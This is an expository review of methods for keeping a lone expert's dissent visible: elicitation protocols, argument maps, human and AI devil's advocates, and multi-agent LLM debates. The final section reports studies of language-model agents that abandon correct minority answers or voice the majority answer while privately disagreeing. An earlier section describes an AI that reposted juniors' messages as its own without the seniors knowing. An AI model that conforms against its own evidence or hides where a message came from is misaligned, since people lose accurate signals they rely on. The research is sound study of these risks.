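The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets experts discuss a question without having to agree on an answer. Experts first study the question and give a private estimate. They then see one another's estimates, discuss them, and give a second private estimate. Analysts pool the second estimates, usually with equal weights. Because the second estimate is private, experts can change their minds without having to admit to colleagues that they were wrong.

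Experts who estimate a quantity usually give four answers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that this format reduces overconfidence compared with asking for fixed percentiles, and say it has helped get numbers from experts who might otherwise refuse to give any.

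Suppose the lone expert on the ten-member panel hears that a backup system covers one of the failures she had in mind, and lowers her private estimate from 20% to 10%. If nobody else moves, the linear pool is 1.1%, and the precaution is still worth its cost. If she lowers it to 5% instead, the pool drops to 0.6% and the precaution is no longer worth it. But if her argument also persuades the other nine to go up from 0.1% to 0.6%, the pool is back above 1%, and both sides have learned something without having to agree.

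IDEA doesn't remove the pressure to conform, because the experts know who is in the minority before they answer again. But it collects two private estimates from each expert, so an official can see how much each expert's estimate changed. A SHELF session also starts with private estimates but ends with only a shared one.

How much the discussion adds is less clear. It made the students in Gürçay and colleagues' experiment more accurate, but on questions whose answers anyone could look up. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues (2018) write in *The value of performance weights and discussion in aggregated expert judgements* that the best way to handle interaction between experts is still disputed, as are the merits of performance weights. IDEA is a sensible choice for now, particularly for a panel with an outlier, because it lets people correct mistakes without making agreement the goal.

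### Publishing every estimate

With any of these methods, a panel can publish the individual estimates beside the pooled figure. Readers can then see whether 2.1% means that ten people are mildly worried or that one is very worried. They can also try another formula or give the experts different weights. Publishing the estimates takes almost no extra work, since the analysts need them to calculate the pooled figure.

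There are reasonable objections to showing officials each expert's probabilities separately. Officials may pick whichever expert supports what they already wanted to do. Experts may be less candid if their names appear, although the report can use numbers instead of names. A page of ten curves for each of 50 quantities would be hard to read. And officials who see nine low numbers and one high one may go with the majority, in effect taking the median without realizing it.

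The last objection is a reason to publish a pooled figure as well, and to choose the formula before anyone gives an estimate. Hemming and colleagues note that in classical model studies, the experts or decision makers usually agree beforehand to use whichever combination scores best on the test questions. Any panel could make a similar commitment. Otherwise, an official who sees the ten-member panel's estimates first can choose between 0.1% and 2.1% and present either choice as a technical one.

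Williams and colleagues mention another option, which is to run the whole analysis once for each expert. For the ten-member panel, that means comparing a precaution that costs 1 with the loss that each expert expects it to prevent:

| If this estimate is right | Expected loss prevented | Net gain from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (nine experts) | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 20% (one expert) | 20 | +19 |

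Taking the precaution wastes 0.9 if the nine are right, and refusing it gives up 19 if the lone expert is right. Refusing therefore makes sense only if officials are more than about 95% sure that the nine are right. Report writers could explain this in one sentence, and officials could then debate whether they are that sure instead of which formula to use. None of these studies tested whether officials given the individual estimates make better decisions than those given only a pooled figure.

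## Can argument maps keep a dissenting line of reasoning visible?

An argument map can show why one expert on the ten-member panel said 20%, while a list of individual estimates shows only that she did. The map is a diagram or database of claims linked by support and objection, so a reader can follow the lone expert's reasoning one claim at a time and see which of her claims anyone has answered.

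### Questions, positions and arguments

Most mapping tools build on issue-based information systems (IBIS), which Werner Kunz and the design theorist Horst Rittel described in 1970. In IBIS, an issue is a question the group has to answer, and a position is a possible answer. Arguments support or oppose a position or another argument, so a map can grow many layers deep.

Earlier tools mostly served small meetings, where a facilitator drew the map while everyone talked. Mark Klein, a researcher at MIT, wanted large crowds to build one online. *The MIT Collaboratorium* (Klein, 2007) sets out the rules of the system that became the Deliberatorium. Each post makes one point, sits beneath the claim it addresses, and must not repeat a point already on the map. Nobody may edit someone else's post to undermine it, so anyone who disagrees has to add an objection.

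Kialo, a public debating site, uses a simpler kind of argument map. A debate starts with a thesis, and every other claim supports or opposes the claim above it. Users vote on how much impact each claim has. According to *GraphNLI* (2022), strict moderation ensures that each post is a self-contained claim with reasoning behind it.

This structure resists one common way of losing dissent. If nine people on a forum say that the risk is tiny and one says it isn't, a reader sees nine posts against one. On a map, nine people who give the same reason share one entry, and the lone expert's objection gets an entry of its own. It stays attached to the claim it disputes, and the empty space beneath it shows that nobody has replied. (Polis doesn't allow replies, so it can't show this.)

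### When does a warning stand?

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung gives rules for deciding which arguments in a debate survive. He reduces a debate to a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. The theory does not depend on what the arguments say or how many people believe them. An argument $A$ is acceptable with respect to a set $S$ if $S$ defends it against every attack, meaning that for every argument $B$ that attacks $A$, some argument in $S$ attacks $B$.

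Let $F(S)$ be all the arguments that $S$ defends. A cautious reader can start with the empty set and apply $F$ repeatedly until nothing changes. Dung calls the result the grounded extension. The ten-member panel's dispute about its safety systems has three arguments:

- $W$, the warning: "Both safety systems share a power supply, so one failure could disable them both."
- $R$, the rebuttal: "A backup generator would keep them running."
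- $D$, the reply: "Nobody has tested the generator under full load."

Here $R$ attacks $W$ and $D$ attacks $R$, which gives

$$F(\varnothing)=\{D\},\qquad F(\{D\})=\{D,W\},\qquad F(\{D,W\})=\{D,W\}$$

Nothing attacks the reply, $D$, so the reader accepts it first. $D$ defeats the rebuttal, $R$, which is the only attack on the warning, $W$, so the reader then accepts the warning too. Without $D$, the reader would accept $R$ and reject $W$. The number of experts on each side, nine for the rebuttal and one for the reply, doesn't affect the result.

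The ban on repetition protects a minority as well as saving readers time. Suppose a colleague adds "the site has emergency power," which restates the rebuttal, and the lone expert doesn't notice. A reader who sees no reply to this second version accepts it and rejects her warning, although she has already answered the point. If all nine colleagues posted their own versions, she would have to answer every one. Merging the duplicates lets a single answer cover them all.

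The rules also favor whoever posts last. Dung describes his theory as an account of the old saying that "the one who has the last word laughs best." If a colleague replies that the manufacturer tested this model of generator at full load, and nobody answers, the warning is defeated again.

But a factory test and an untested installation each cast doubt on the other, so the panel might record the two claims as attacking each other. The grounded extension is then empty, because every argument has an attacker that the cautious reader can't rule out. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments that have no internal conflict and defend all their members. Of the two here, one contains the warning and the lone expert's reply, and the other contains the rebuttal and the factory test. A report that printed both would give officials a coherent version of each side's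 case, while the cautious rule would give them no arguments at all.

### Finding the premise that matters

Suppose all ten experts agree that a long power cut is almost certain within ten years, and that a catastrophe will follow if both safety systems fail during it. They also agree that each system has a 3% chance of failing by itself. The nine treat these failures as independent and multiply them, which gives 0.09%, or roughly 0.1%. The lone expert thinks there is also a 20% chance that the generator will fail under full load and take both systems down with it. Their map might look like this:

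- Question: How likely is a catastrophe within ten years?
  - Position: About 0.1%.
    - Reason: Two separate systems rarely fail together.
      - Objection: They share a power supply, so one failure could disable both.
        - Objection: The backup generator would keep them running. **(The disagreement turns on this premise.)**
          - Objection: Nobody has tested it under full load.
  - Position: About 20%.
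    - Reason: The generator has a 20% chance of failing under full load.

The lone expert and her colleagues disagree about the precaution only because they disagree about how likely the generator is to fail. The panel can now look for evidence about the generator, which is much easier than settling who has better judgment about catastrophes. The precaution is worth taking if the generator's chance of failure is above about 0.9%, so one successful test wouldn't be enough to dismiss the warning.

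Someone has to find this premise by asking each expert which claim would change their estimate the most if it were false, since drawing the map doesn't identify it automatically. The experts also have to write their probabilities into the map, because the basic IBIS format has no separate place for them.

### Maps compared with forums

Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015) describes a 2012 experiment in which researchers invited supporters of the Italian Democratic Party to discuss electoral reform online for three weeks. They divided 640 people into four equal groups, two using a forum and two using the Deliberatorium. In total, 373 people logged in and 194 posted.

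| | Forum | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 290 | 78 |
| Hours of moderation | 3 | 42 |
| Hours spent turning the discussion into a map afterwards | 160 | None |

The forum produced nearly four times as many ideas as the map, but fewer than half as many arguments per idea. A map seems to get ideas examined more thoroughly, but the forum was better at getting people to contribute them, and a dissenter's warning can't be examined until it is posted.

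Two later accounts of the experiment differ in emphasis. Calabretta (2018), in *Supporting argumentation in online political debate*, reports that the forum produced more activity and that its users thought they had collaborated better, while map users viewed and rated other people's posts more. Klein, Spada and Paulson acknowledge that people found the map less intuitive, but report more interactions and a more respectful tone among its users. The two accounts may use different measures of activity. All the participants supported the same party, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well maps work when people deeply disagree.

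*The Medium is the Message* (Klein, 2025) describes a larger randomized trial in which two groups of over 400 people, almost all from the UK, discussed eight newspaper articles. Software rated the rudeness of each post from 0 to 1. The average was 0.19 on the forum and 0.14 on the map, and very rude posts were about twice as common on the forum. Klein thinks people exaggerate on forums because their posts compete for attention, while a map gives every distinct point a place. That would help a lone expert who doesn't want to exaggerate to be noticed. But the software is unreliable. Klein notes that it gave a very low score to a sarcastic remark about someone being a "quote unquote expert," which is the kind of remark a dissenter might face.

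Anastasiou and De Liddo (2023), in *BCause*, compared a plain chat with three versions of an IBIS-style tool in a study of 216 paid online workers. They report less polarization and a more cohesive discussion with the structured tool. Cohesion isn't obviously good for a dissenter, but it probably helps that two of the versions have users record how far they agree with a position before they see how far others agree, which makes copying harder.

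Plain maps can also feel impersonal. *Socially augmented argumentation tools* reports that adding a dashboard with information about the participants and their interactions improved mutual understanding and made individual decisions more accurate. The three experiments with forums or chat provide only indirect evidence about dissent, because none tested whether a correct warning given to only one participant would survive the discussion.

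There is less evidence about real use. Mark Klein says on his MIT web page that thousands of people have used the Deliberatorium at organizations including Intel and the US Bureau of Land Management. *Learning From Revisions* (2021) counted 1,628 debates on Kialo in June 2020, containing 124,312 distinct claims. Anastasiou and De Liddo say that mapping tools have generally not spread widely, mainly because people find them hard to use.

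### How a majority can still bury an argument

Most platforms let people rate arguments, and sorting by those ratings favors the majority, as it does in a real-time Delphi. A low total is also hard to interpret, because readers often can't tell whether other people rejected a claim or never saw it. *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact* (2020) collected 47,219 claims from Kialo, and only 19,512 had three or more impact votes. Listing unanswered objections first would serve dissenters better than sorting by rating.

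Moderators can obscure a dissenting argument when they place or merge posts. In the Italian experiment, each post on the map stayed pending until a moderator had checked it, and according to Participedia, a biased moderator could put a post where its author never intended it to go. An editor merging duplicates might also decide that "nobody has tested the generator under full load" repeats an earlier post saying "the generator may be unreliable." Merging them would make the map tidier but remove the only one of the two claims that somebody could check. Klein says that software can mostly automate the search for duplicates by comparing the meaning of posts, but it could easily match these two by mistake. A platform could guard against this by keeping the original wording under the merged entry and letting the author undo the merge.

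Large maps also go unread. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) notes that as the number of participants grows, nobody can read and evaluate everything. An official could read an average Kialo debate, which had about 76 claims, but probably not a map of a national consultation. *Enabling Large-Scale Deliberation Using Attention-Mediation Metrics* (Klein, 2012) proposes using measurements of the map to direct people to the parts that need their attention. Software could also apply Dung's rules and list the arguments that nobody has defeated.

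*Reason Against the Machine* (2021) notes that an argument isn't necessarily sound just because no one has refuted it. On a busy map, many objections will go unanswered because nobody has got to them or can be bothered to reply. Dung's cautious rule accepts them all, so it preserves baseless objections as well as sound warnings.

Dung's rules also treat every attack as decisive. The lone expert's reply defeats the rebuttal whether the generator's chance of failing is 20% or 0.2%. At 0.2%, the total risk would be about 0.3% and the precaution wouldn't be worth taking, but the map would still show her warning as undefeated.

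Counting the arguments on each side doesn't measure their strength. *GraphNLI* found that in the vast majority of Kialo debates, between 40% and 60% of the links are supporting ones, and the evidence can't be that evenly balanced on every topic. The count can also mislead because each reply addresses only the claim directly above it, as *Who has the last word?* (2019) explains. A claim that supports an objection is therefore a supporting link, even though it weakens the thesis. Officials need each side's probability estimates as well as its reasons, preferably attached to the premise the two sides disagree on.

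### Language models that build maps

Turning the Italian forum into a map took 160 hours, so it makes sense to try using a language model for this work. In *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Singh (2026) tested models on the related task of identifying speakers' values, the tensions between those values, and points of agreement. Singh scored the results with F1, which combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

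In the first round of tests, on five UK parliamentary debates, a small model scored between 0.28 and 0.35, depending on the instructions. Two people who did the same task independently scored only about 0.5 when Singh compared them with each other, so even careful readers disagree about what a discussion contains. More worryingly, the model reported a consensus without finding several speakers who endorsed it, which partly explains its score of 0.14 on points of agreement. An official reading such a map could think that a dispute was already settled. But Singh used small, older models and later improved the instructions, so the best systems of 2026 can probably do better.

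The two readers met and agreed on a final list of 35 items for these debates, including 18 that only one of them had originally found. If two models differ as much as these readers did, a developer who keeps only the arguments both models extract, hoping to make a map more reliable, would discard many valid points. A lone expert's unusual argument could easily be among them.

Using one AI model to check another's map may not help much either. Singh found that an AI judge's ratings tended to correlate slightly negatively with scores based on human annotations. More elaborate instructions aren't guaranteed to help. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.2 on labeling arguments in two standard datasets, and says it is unclear whether prompting models to reason improves this kind of work.

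Both studies focus on which models and instructions work best, rather than on whether models miss unusual arguments more often than common ones. The DeliberationBank study found a gap for outlying opinions, which is a reason to expect that models do miss unusual arguments more often. Researchers could test this directly at little expense by planting one unusual argument in each of 100 transcripts and one common argument in each of another 100, then counting how many of each appear in the maps.

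Models can also add arguments that nobody has made. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot looked for missing arguments and added them to a chat. On an argument map, such a bot could post an objection that a dissenter was afraid to raise. It could also overwhelm her, because a model can write 50 objections to her warning in a minute, and under Dung's rules a single unanswered objection defeats it. A platform could label machine-written objections and ignore them when calculating which arguments stand, until a participant is willing to defend them.

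## Does a devil's advocate, human or AI, make a group take dissent seriously?

An argument map can display an objection, but people still have to think about it. One old way to make them do so is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's preferred option whatever they personally believe. A group can do this even when nobody disagrees or when dissenters keep quiet. Language models make this easy, and no employee has to risk their career by objecting to the boss's plan.

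### Assigned and sincere dissent

Research partly supports using human devil's advocates. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 summary of the research found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* reports that groups also did better with a devil's advocate than when they relied on experts and had no built-in conflict. The same was true of dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions instead of only criticizing the first one.

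The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) includes her account of an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant saw arguments that seemed to come from other people, but the researchers had prepared them all in advance. Two of these people favored low compensation, as the participant did. In some groups, a third argued for high compensation and was presented either as sincere or as someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. His arguments were identical either way. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

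Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that sincere dissent stimulated more original thought than a devil's advocate, who mostly prompted people to find further support for the view they already held. Their follow-up study measured the number and quality of participants' solutions, and varied whether participants knew what the advocate really believed. The sincere dissenter did better than every kind of advocate, including one who was known to believe the assigned position.

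These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because he compared having a devil's advocate to having no opposition, while Nemeth compared it to having real opposition. A group without a dissenter probably gains from appointing a devil's advocate, but a group that already has a dissenter would do better to hear from her. On the ten-member panel, an appointed advocate might say that rare events do sometimes happen, which the other members have heard before. The lone expert can explain what is wrong with the power supply and respond when the others mention the backup generator.

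In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says you can't argue with someone who is pretending. She also says that, as Asch found, a single challenger frees others to disagree even if the challenger is wrong. An AI advocate with mediocre arguments might therefore still be useful if it makes a lone expert more willing to speak.

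### Facts that groups hear but don't use

An AI that joins a discussion can help dissent by getting a fact or opinion heard, making the dissenter feel less isolated, or leading the group to a better decision. The experiments suggest that an AI often achieves one of these without another, so success at one may not be evidence of success at the others.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 1,475 people. They asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The facts formed a hidden profile, in which Eldoron was the best choice overall but each member's own facts favored Myloria. Some groups had no help, some saw a short reminder to share information, some had a human facilitator, and the rest had an AI facilitator based on GPT-4o. The AI tracked pros and cons and called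 on quiet members by name, but it didn't argue against anyone.

Groups with the AI mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than unassisted groups. All five members contributed a new fact in 61% of the AI groups, compared with 39% of the unassisted groups. But only 23% of the AI groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the unassisted groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

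The AI groups had often heard enough to choose correctly. If they had counted the good and bad points raised in their own discussions, 63% would have picked Eldoron. Their choices followed the facts about Myloria, the early favorite, more closely than the facts about Eldoron. In the town with the dam, a tool like this might get the engineer to mention the old survey, but the town might still build on the fault.

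### How the dissenter feels

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied groups in which the dissenter also had the least power. They divided 96 Korean participants into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" to choose a team leader or a contractor. The instructions steered the seniors toward a safe option and the junior toward a bold one. Juniors also believed that the seniors' evaluation would affect their pay.

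Every group held one discussion without AI and one with an AI system. In some groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments to the majority view. In the others, it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this feature. A longer manuscript on the experiment, *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, gives the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

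| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The AI's own counterarguments didn't raise psychological safety, which here means feeling free to disagree, but they did make juniors feel less marginalized. One junior said that with the AI dissenting too, she no longer felt like the only one who stood out.

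The AI relayed the juniors' messages to protect them, but this backfired. Seniors gave the AI's messages little weight, and one explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors then watched the group dismiss their opinions and couldn't defend them as their own. Lee and Lee say the relay increased participation, but the juniors sent about as many messages as before, and the evidence that they wrote longer ones is weak.

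Final decisions matched the seniors' preference 80% of the time, so even the juniors who felt better had little effect on the outcome. The tasks had no correct answer, so this doesn't show that the groups decided badly. The sample was small, with about a dozen juniors for each AI system. The researchers also assigned the juniors their opinions, and people who sincerely held those opinions might have argued more persuasively.

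A Google DeepMind team found a similar gap between how a discussion felt and what happened in it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide real donations between charities. The second study, with 225 groups, compared discussions without AI to discussions with one of two AI facilitators. One facilitator mainly summarized, while the other looked for problems such as members agreeing without giving reasons.

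Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But members' shares of the conversation were no more equal with one, and groups sent slightly fewer messages of their own, 14 per round instead of 15. Agreement didn't rise significantly either, though it had little room to rise because groups already agreed closely without AI. They also knew closer agreement would give their choices more weight in the final donation.

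The facilitators did affect where some of the money went. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received 5.5 percentage points less when the AI looked for problems and 3.8 points less when it summarized. The transcripts suggest that the AI repeated unusual proposals, which then became reference points for the group. If so, an AI could give a minority view more influence just by restating it. Restating a careless suggestion would have the same effect, and participants would probably not notice, since they thought the facilitator was helping everyone.

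### Does the decision improve?

The early evidence on AI devil's advocates was weak. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 350 people in 120 groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw a prediction from an AI model that the researchers had deliberately trained on skewed data. The devil's advocate, based on GPT-3.5, argued against either this prediction or the group's initial majority opinion. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied to people throughout the discussion.

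Of the four versions, only the one that argued against the AI prediction throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy. The improvement was about 0.14 standard deviations and barely significant ($p=0.047$), which is weak evidence given that four versions were tested. It came mainly on the kinds of defendants the prediction model had seen in training, rather than on those for whom its predictions were least reliable. Arguing against the majority, as a devil's advocate traditionally does, had no significant effect, although only 40 groups tried it.

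People in the most accurate groups also rated their own performance and their teamwork lowest. A less pleasant discussion can therefore be more useful, and an organization that chose its AI system by user satisfaction might have rejected the only version that helped.

A newer experiment had a much larger effect. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates, using facts divided among the members. GPT-5 followed the conversation and could summarize it, nudge a quiet member, or argue for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It had no information about which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups without AI (33%). With AI, 26 of 46 groups did (57%), whether the AI wrote to each member privately or to the whole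 group.

This is good evidence that the AI facilitator as a whole helps, but it doesn't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, since nearly everyone with a facilitator saw a summary and most also saw an objection. Each member's facts also pointed to a different candidate, so dissenters didn't face a majority that began by favoring the same wrong answer. In the host-city experiment, all five members started with facts that favored Myloria.

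The measure of success may also explain some of the gain. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, so a group that split two to one in favor of that candidate failed. Groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, and about 60% more of their messages expressed agreement with a choice, after adjusting for how much they talked. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading the third member when the other two were already right. That is useful, but it is almost the opposite of helping a lone member who is right when the other two are wrong.

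Researchers could test this directly by giving one member a decisive fact and leading everyone else to favor the same wrong option. The AI would give some groups only summaries and others both summaries and objections. Researchers could then compare how often each kind of group adopted the lone member's view. They would also need groups in which the lone member was wrong, to see whether the AI helped bad arguments just as much.

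### Group polarization

Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarization. People may shift toward whatever the group seems to approve of, and they also hear more arguments for the majority's side. If nine members of the panel each give a different reason for thinking the risk is tiny and the tenth gives one reason for alarm, even an open-minded member may come away more confident that the risk is tiny.

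Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus or Diversity*, tested whether an AI could prevent this by supplying the missing arguments. They built profiles of different viewpoints from a survey of over 12,000 people in the Netherlands. Sixteen master's students then discussed two climate policies in groups of four. In one session, the AI picked a viewpoint that nobody had expressed and argued from it, using published evidence. In the other, it summarized the discussion and looked for common ground.

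Two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned when the AI looked for common ground, while most groups became more moderate when it argued for missing viewpoints. The students said this second version did more to bring in new arguments and, to a lesser extent, to make it easier to disagree.

Xia and colleagues call their results descriptive because they studied only four groups. They had no discussion without AI for comparison, so one version may have reduced polarization or the other may have increased it. Moderating a group can also make it less accurate if it leans toward the right answer from the start and the AI pulls it back toward the middle.

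### Stating a minority view fairly

An AI that speaks for a minority can easily argue for something the minority doesn't believe. A better goal is a steelman, the strongest version of a position, stated so that its holders would accept it. If the AI tells the panel that "some members worry about unforeseen failures," the lone expert might agree, but the statement leaves out her best argument. If the AI instead warns about sabotage, which she has never thought likely, her colleagues can refute the warning and believe they have answered her. To steelman her position, the AI would say that both safety systems depend on one backup generator, that nobody has tested it under full load, and that she thinks it has a 20% chance of failing.

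A polite paraphrase can weaken an argument. In an illustration from *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, a junior member writes privately that Candidate 1 may be better suited to a government-run company than a private one. The AI turns this objection into a general remark about hiring, telling the group that experienced, stable candidates may fit well in public enterprises, depending on the company, and asking what people think.

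The simplest way to catch this is to show the statement to the person who holds the view before anyone else sees it. In the DeliberationBank study, people rated how well a summary reflected their opinion, and they could rate a steelman in a similar way. It would help to ask separately whether the statement leaves out the person's strongest reason and whether it adds anything they don't believe, because a single rating could hide either problem. If the AI speaks for people who aren't in the room, as it did in the climate discussions, the organizers could ask others who hold that view.

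A harder test would mix the AI's statement of a view with several written by people who hold it, and see whether others who hold it could pick out the AI's. If they couldn't, the AI has probably captured how they think. But their approval doesn't prove that the statement is the strongest version, since people don't always know the best argument for their own position. Someone who disagrees with the view could help by saying which version is hardest to answer.

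### Do people stop listening to routine objections?

An AI that objects to everything gives people a good reason to ignore it. Suppose a group makes 100 decisions and five of them are seriously flawed. If the AI objects to all 100, its objections carry no information, because each decision still has a 5% chance of being flawed. If it objects to four of the flawed decisions and ten of the others, about 29% of its objections are justified, which is enough to make them worth considering. A sincere dissenter usually objects selectively, which may be part of why people take her more seriously than an advocate who would have objected anyway.

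Before sending a message, the system that Córdova and colleagues tested rated how helpful each type of intervention would be on a scale from 0 to 100, and it stayed silent unless one scored above 70. The score for an objection depended on how quickly people were agreeing and whether anyone had raised doubts. The AI couldn't tell whether the group's choice was wrong, so an objection of this kind is a good reason to slow down and check, but not evidence of a mistake.

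None of these experiments followed a working team for months, so they can't show whether people gradually learn to ignore routine opposition. The same question arises for organizations with a permanent devil's advocate office. Some seniors dismissed the AI within a single 20-minute discussion, which isn't a good sign. In a longer study, researchers could give some teams an AI that objects at every meeting and others one that objects occasionally, then plant a serious flaw in a plan and see which teams act on the objection to it.

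Another risk is that people who learn to ignore the AI will ignore real dissent too. The relay system deliberately made the junior's opinions look the same as the AI's own objections, so a senior who ignored the AI also ignored the junior. If the lone expert's warning about the generator reached the panel this way, her colleagues could easily mistake it for another automatic objection.

A safer design would mark which objections a member of the group holds, without naming the member. This would give dissenters less protection. The relay's designers mixed the two kinds of message because revealing that anyone disagrees can be dangerous in a group that expects conformity. On a panel of ten, the others might well guess who wrote the warning, but they would at least know that a colleague believed it.

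## Do groups of AI agents abandon correct minority answers?

In the devil's advocate experiments, AI systems joined groups of people. Developers also build groups of only AI agents, and agents already do most of the deliberating on Habermolt. If such agents easily drop minority answers and a town asks ten of them its dam question, they could disregard the engineer's old survey without any person deciding to.

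In multi-agent debate, the usual method, several language models or several copies of one model answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers, often with their reasoning, and answers again. After one or more rounds, a majority vote or a judge (usually another model) decides the final answer. Under a majority vote, a lone agent with the right answer can change the result only by persuading other agents before the vote.

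### Right and wrong majorities

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of three or four agents logic puzzles about knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) and spies (who may do either). The agents debated one character at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion. Debate raised the share of four-character puzzles that teams solved completely from 17% to 69%.

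Agents that began a round in a correct majority stayed correct over 97% of the time. Those that began in a wrong majority seldom corrected themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended the round with the right answer in 34.4% of such cases and GPT-5 Mini in 30.0%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases in one of its teams. These corrections were the changes most strongly associated with a team's final accuracy.

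These figures describe members of the majority. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when only one member has the right answer. It compares groups of three AI agents, run on four fairly small open models, with 500 human group chats. The task was to pick the cards that would test a logical rule. In this table, a group loses the right answer if even one member ends up without it.

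| Who had the right answer at the start | AI groups that lost it | Human groups that lost it |
|---|---|---|
| One member, and the others shared a wrong answer | 46% | 53% |
| One member, and the others gave different wrong answers | 51% | 79% |
| Two members | 49% | 50% (only 8 groups) |
| All three members | 35% | Not reported |

When only one member started with the correct answer, AI groups abandoned it about half the time, and human groups did so more often. The comparison is loose, because the agents were already better at the task and only 96 human groups started with one correct member. The agents also followed majorities more than people did, mentioned less of what only one member had noticed, and settled on an answer sooner. A correct minority answer usually survived only if someone repeated it early in the discussion.

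In the last row, all three agents started with the right answer, yet over a third of the groups abandoned it. These groups had no wrong majority to follow, so something other than conformity must be changing agents' answers.

### Which changes of answer are persuasion?

An agent may change its answer simply because it is asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often this happens. They gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects to five copies of GPT-4o and studied 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered again in three separate conditions: with nothing from its peers, with their answers, and with their answers and reasoning.

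Agents changed 37% of their answers without seeing anything from their peers. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29% to a peer's answer once they could see what the peers had chosen. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

Some of this convergence is therefore justified. When at least one peer had the right answer, agents that were wrong adopted it 33% of the time. Agents that were right adopted a wrong answer 24% of the time, after an adjustment for how many peers already agreed with them. The agents were responding to more than the number of peers who held an answer, but that number mattered a great deal. When the researchers chose the peers' answers, agents finished with the right answer 5.6% of the time if none of four peers had it, 14.0% if one did, 61.2% if two did and 89.2% if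 three did. A single correct peer, like the lone expert on the ten-member panel, helped only a little.

Reading peers' reasoning didn't reliably lead agents to correct answers either. In 487 cases, an agent kept its answer until it saw the reasoning and then switched. It corrected a mistake in 146 of them and made a new one in 166. On all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time after the copies read one another's reasoning, and exactly as often after they reconsidered alone. Reading the reasoning took 57% more text processing. This was one round among identical copies, so longer debates between different models could do better. But Wu and colleagues compared accuracy before and after debate without testing agents that reconsidered alone, so some of their large gain may also have come from a second attempt.

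### When agents withhold dissent

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, offer a mathematical model of when discussion can rescue a group from a wrong majority. It has four behaviors:

- Withholding: an agent whose private answer differs from the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway, with probability $c$.
- Internalization: an agent that has done this adopts the majority's answer privately too, with probability $a$.
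- Reconsideration: an agent that states its own answer may think again, and is more likely to do so the more disagreement it sees.
- Correction: agents that think again tend to end up with the right answer.

The last two combine into a net correction rate, $\gamma$, which is how much more often reconsidering moves agents toward the right answer than away from it. Suppose nearly everyone is wrong. In each round, the small correct minority loses a share $ca$ of its members to withholding and internalization, and gains a share $(1-c)\gamma$ from voiced dissent. It grows if the gain is larger than the loss, which means that withholding must be below the threshold

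$$c^*=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}$$

When $a$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.6, the correct minority shrinks if agents withhold their views more often than a threshold of about 55% of the time. It grows by 27% a round when they withhold 30% of the time and shrinks by 17% a round when they withhold 70% of the time. If agents never internalize what they say ($a = 0$), the threshold rises to 100%, because agents that only pretend to agree can still speak up later. If reconsidering does more harm than good ($\gamma < 0$), the correct minority shrinks even if agents never withhold their views.

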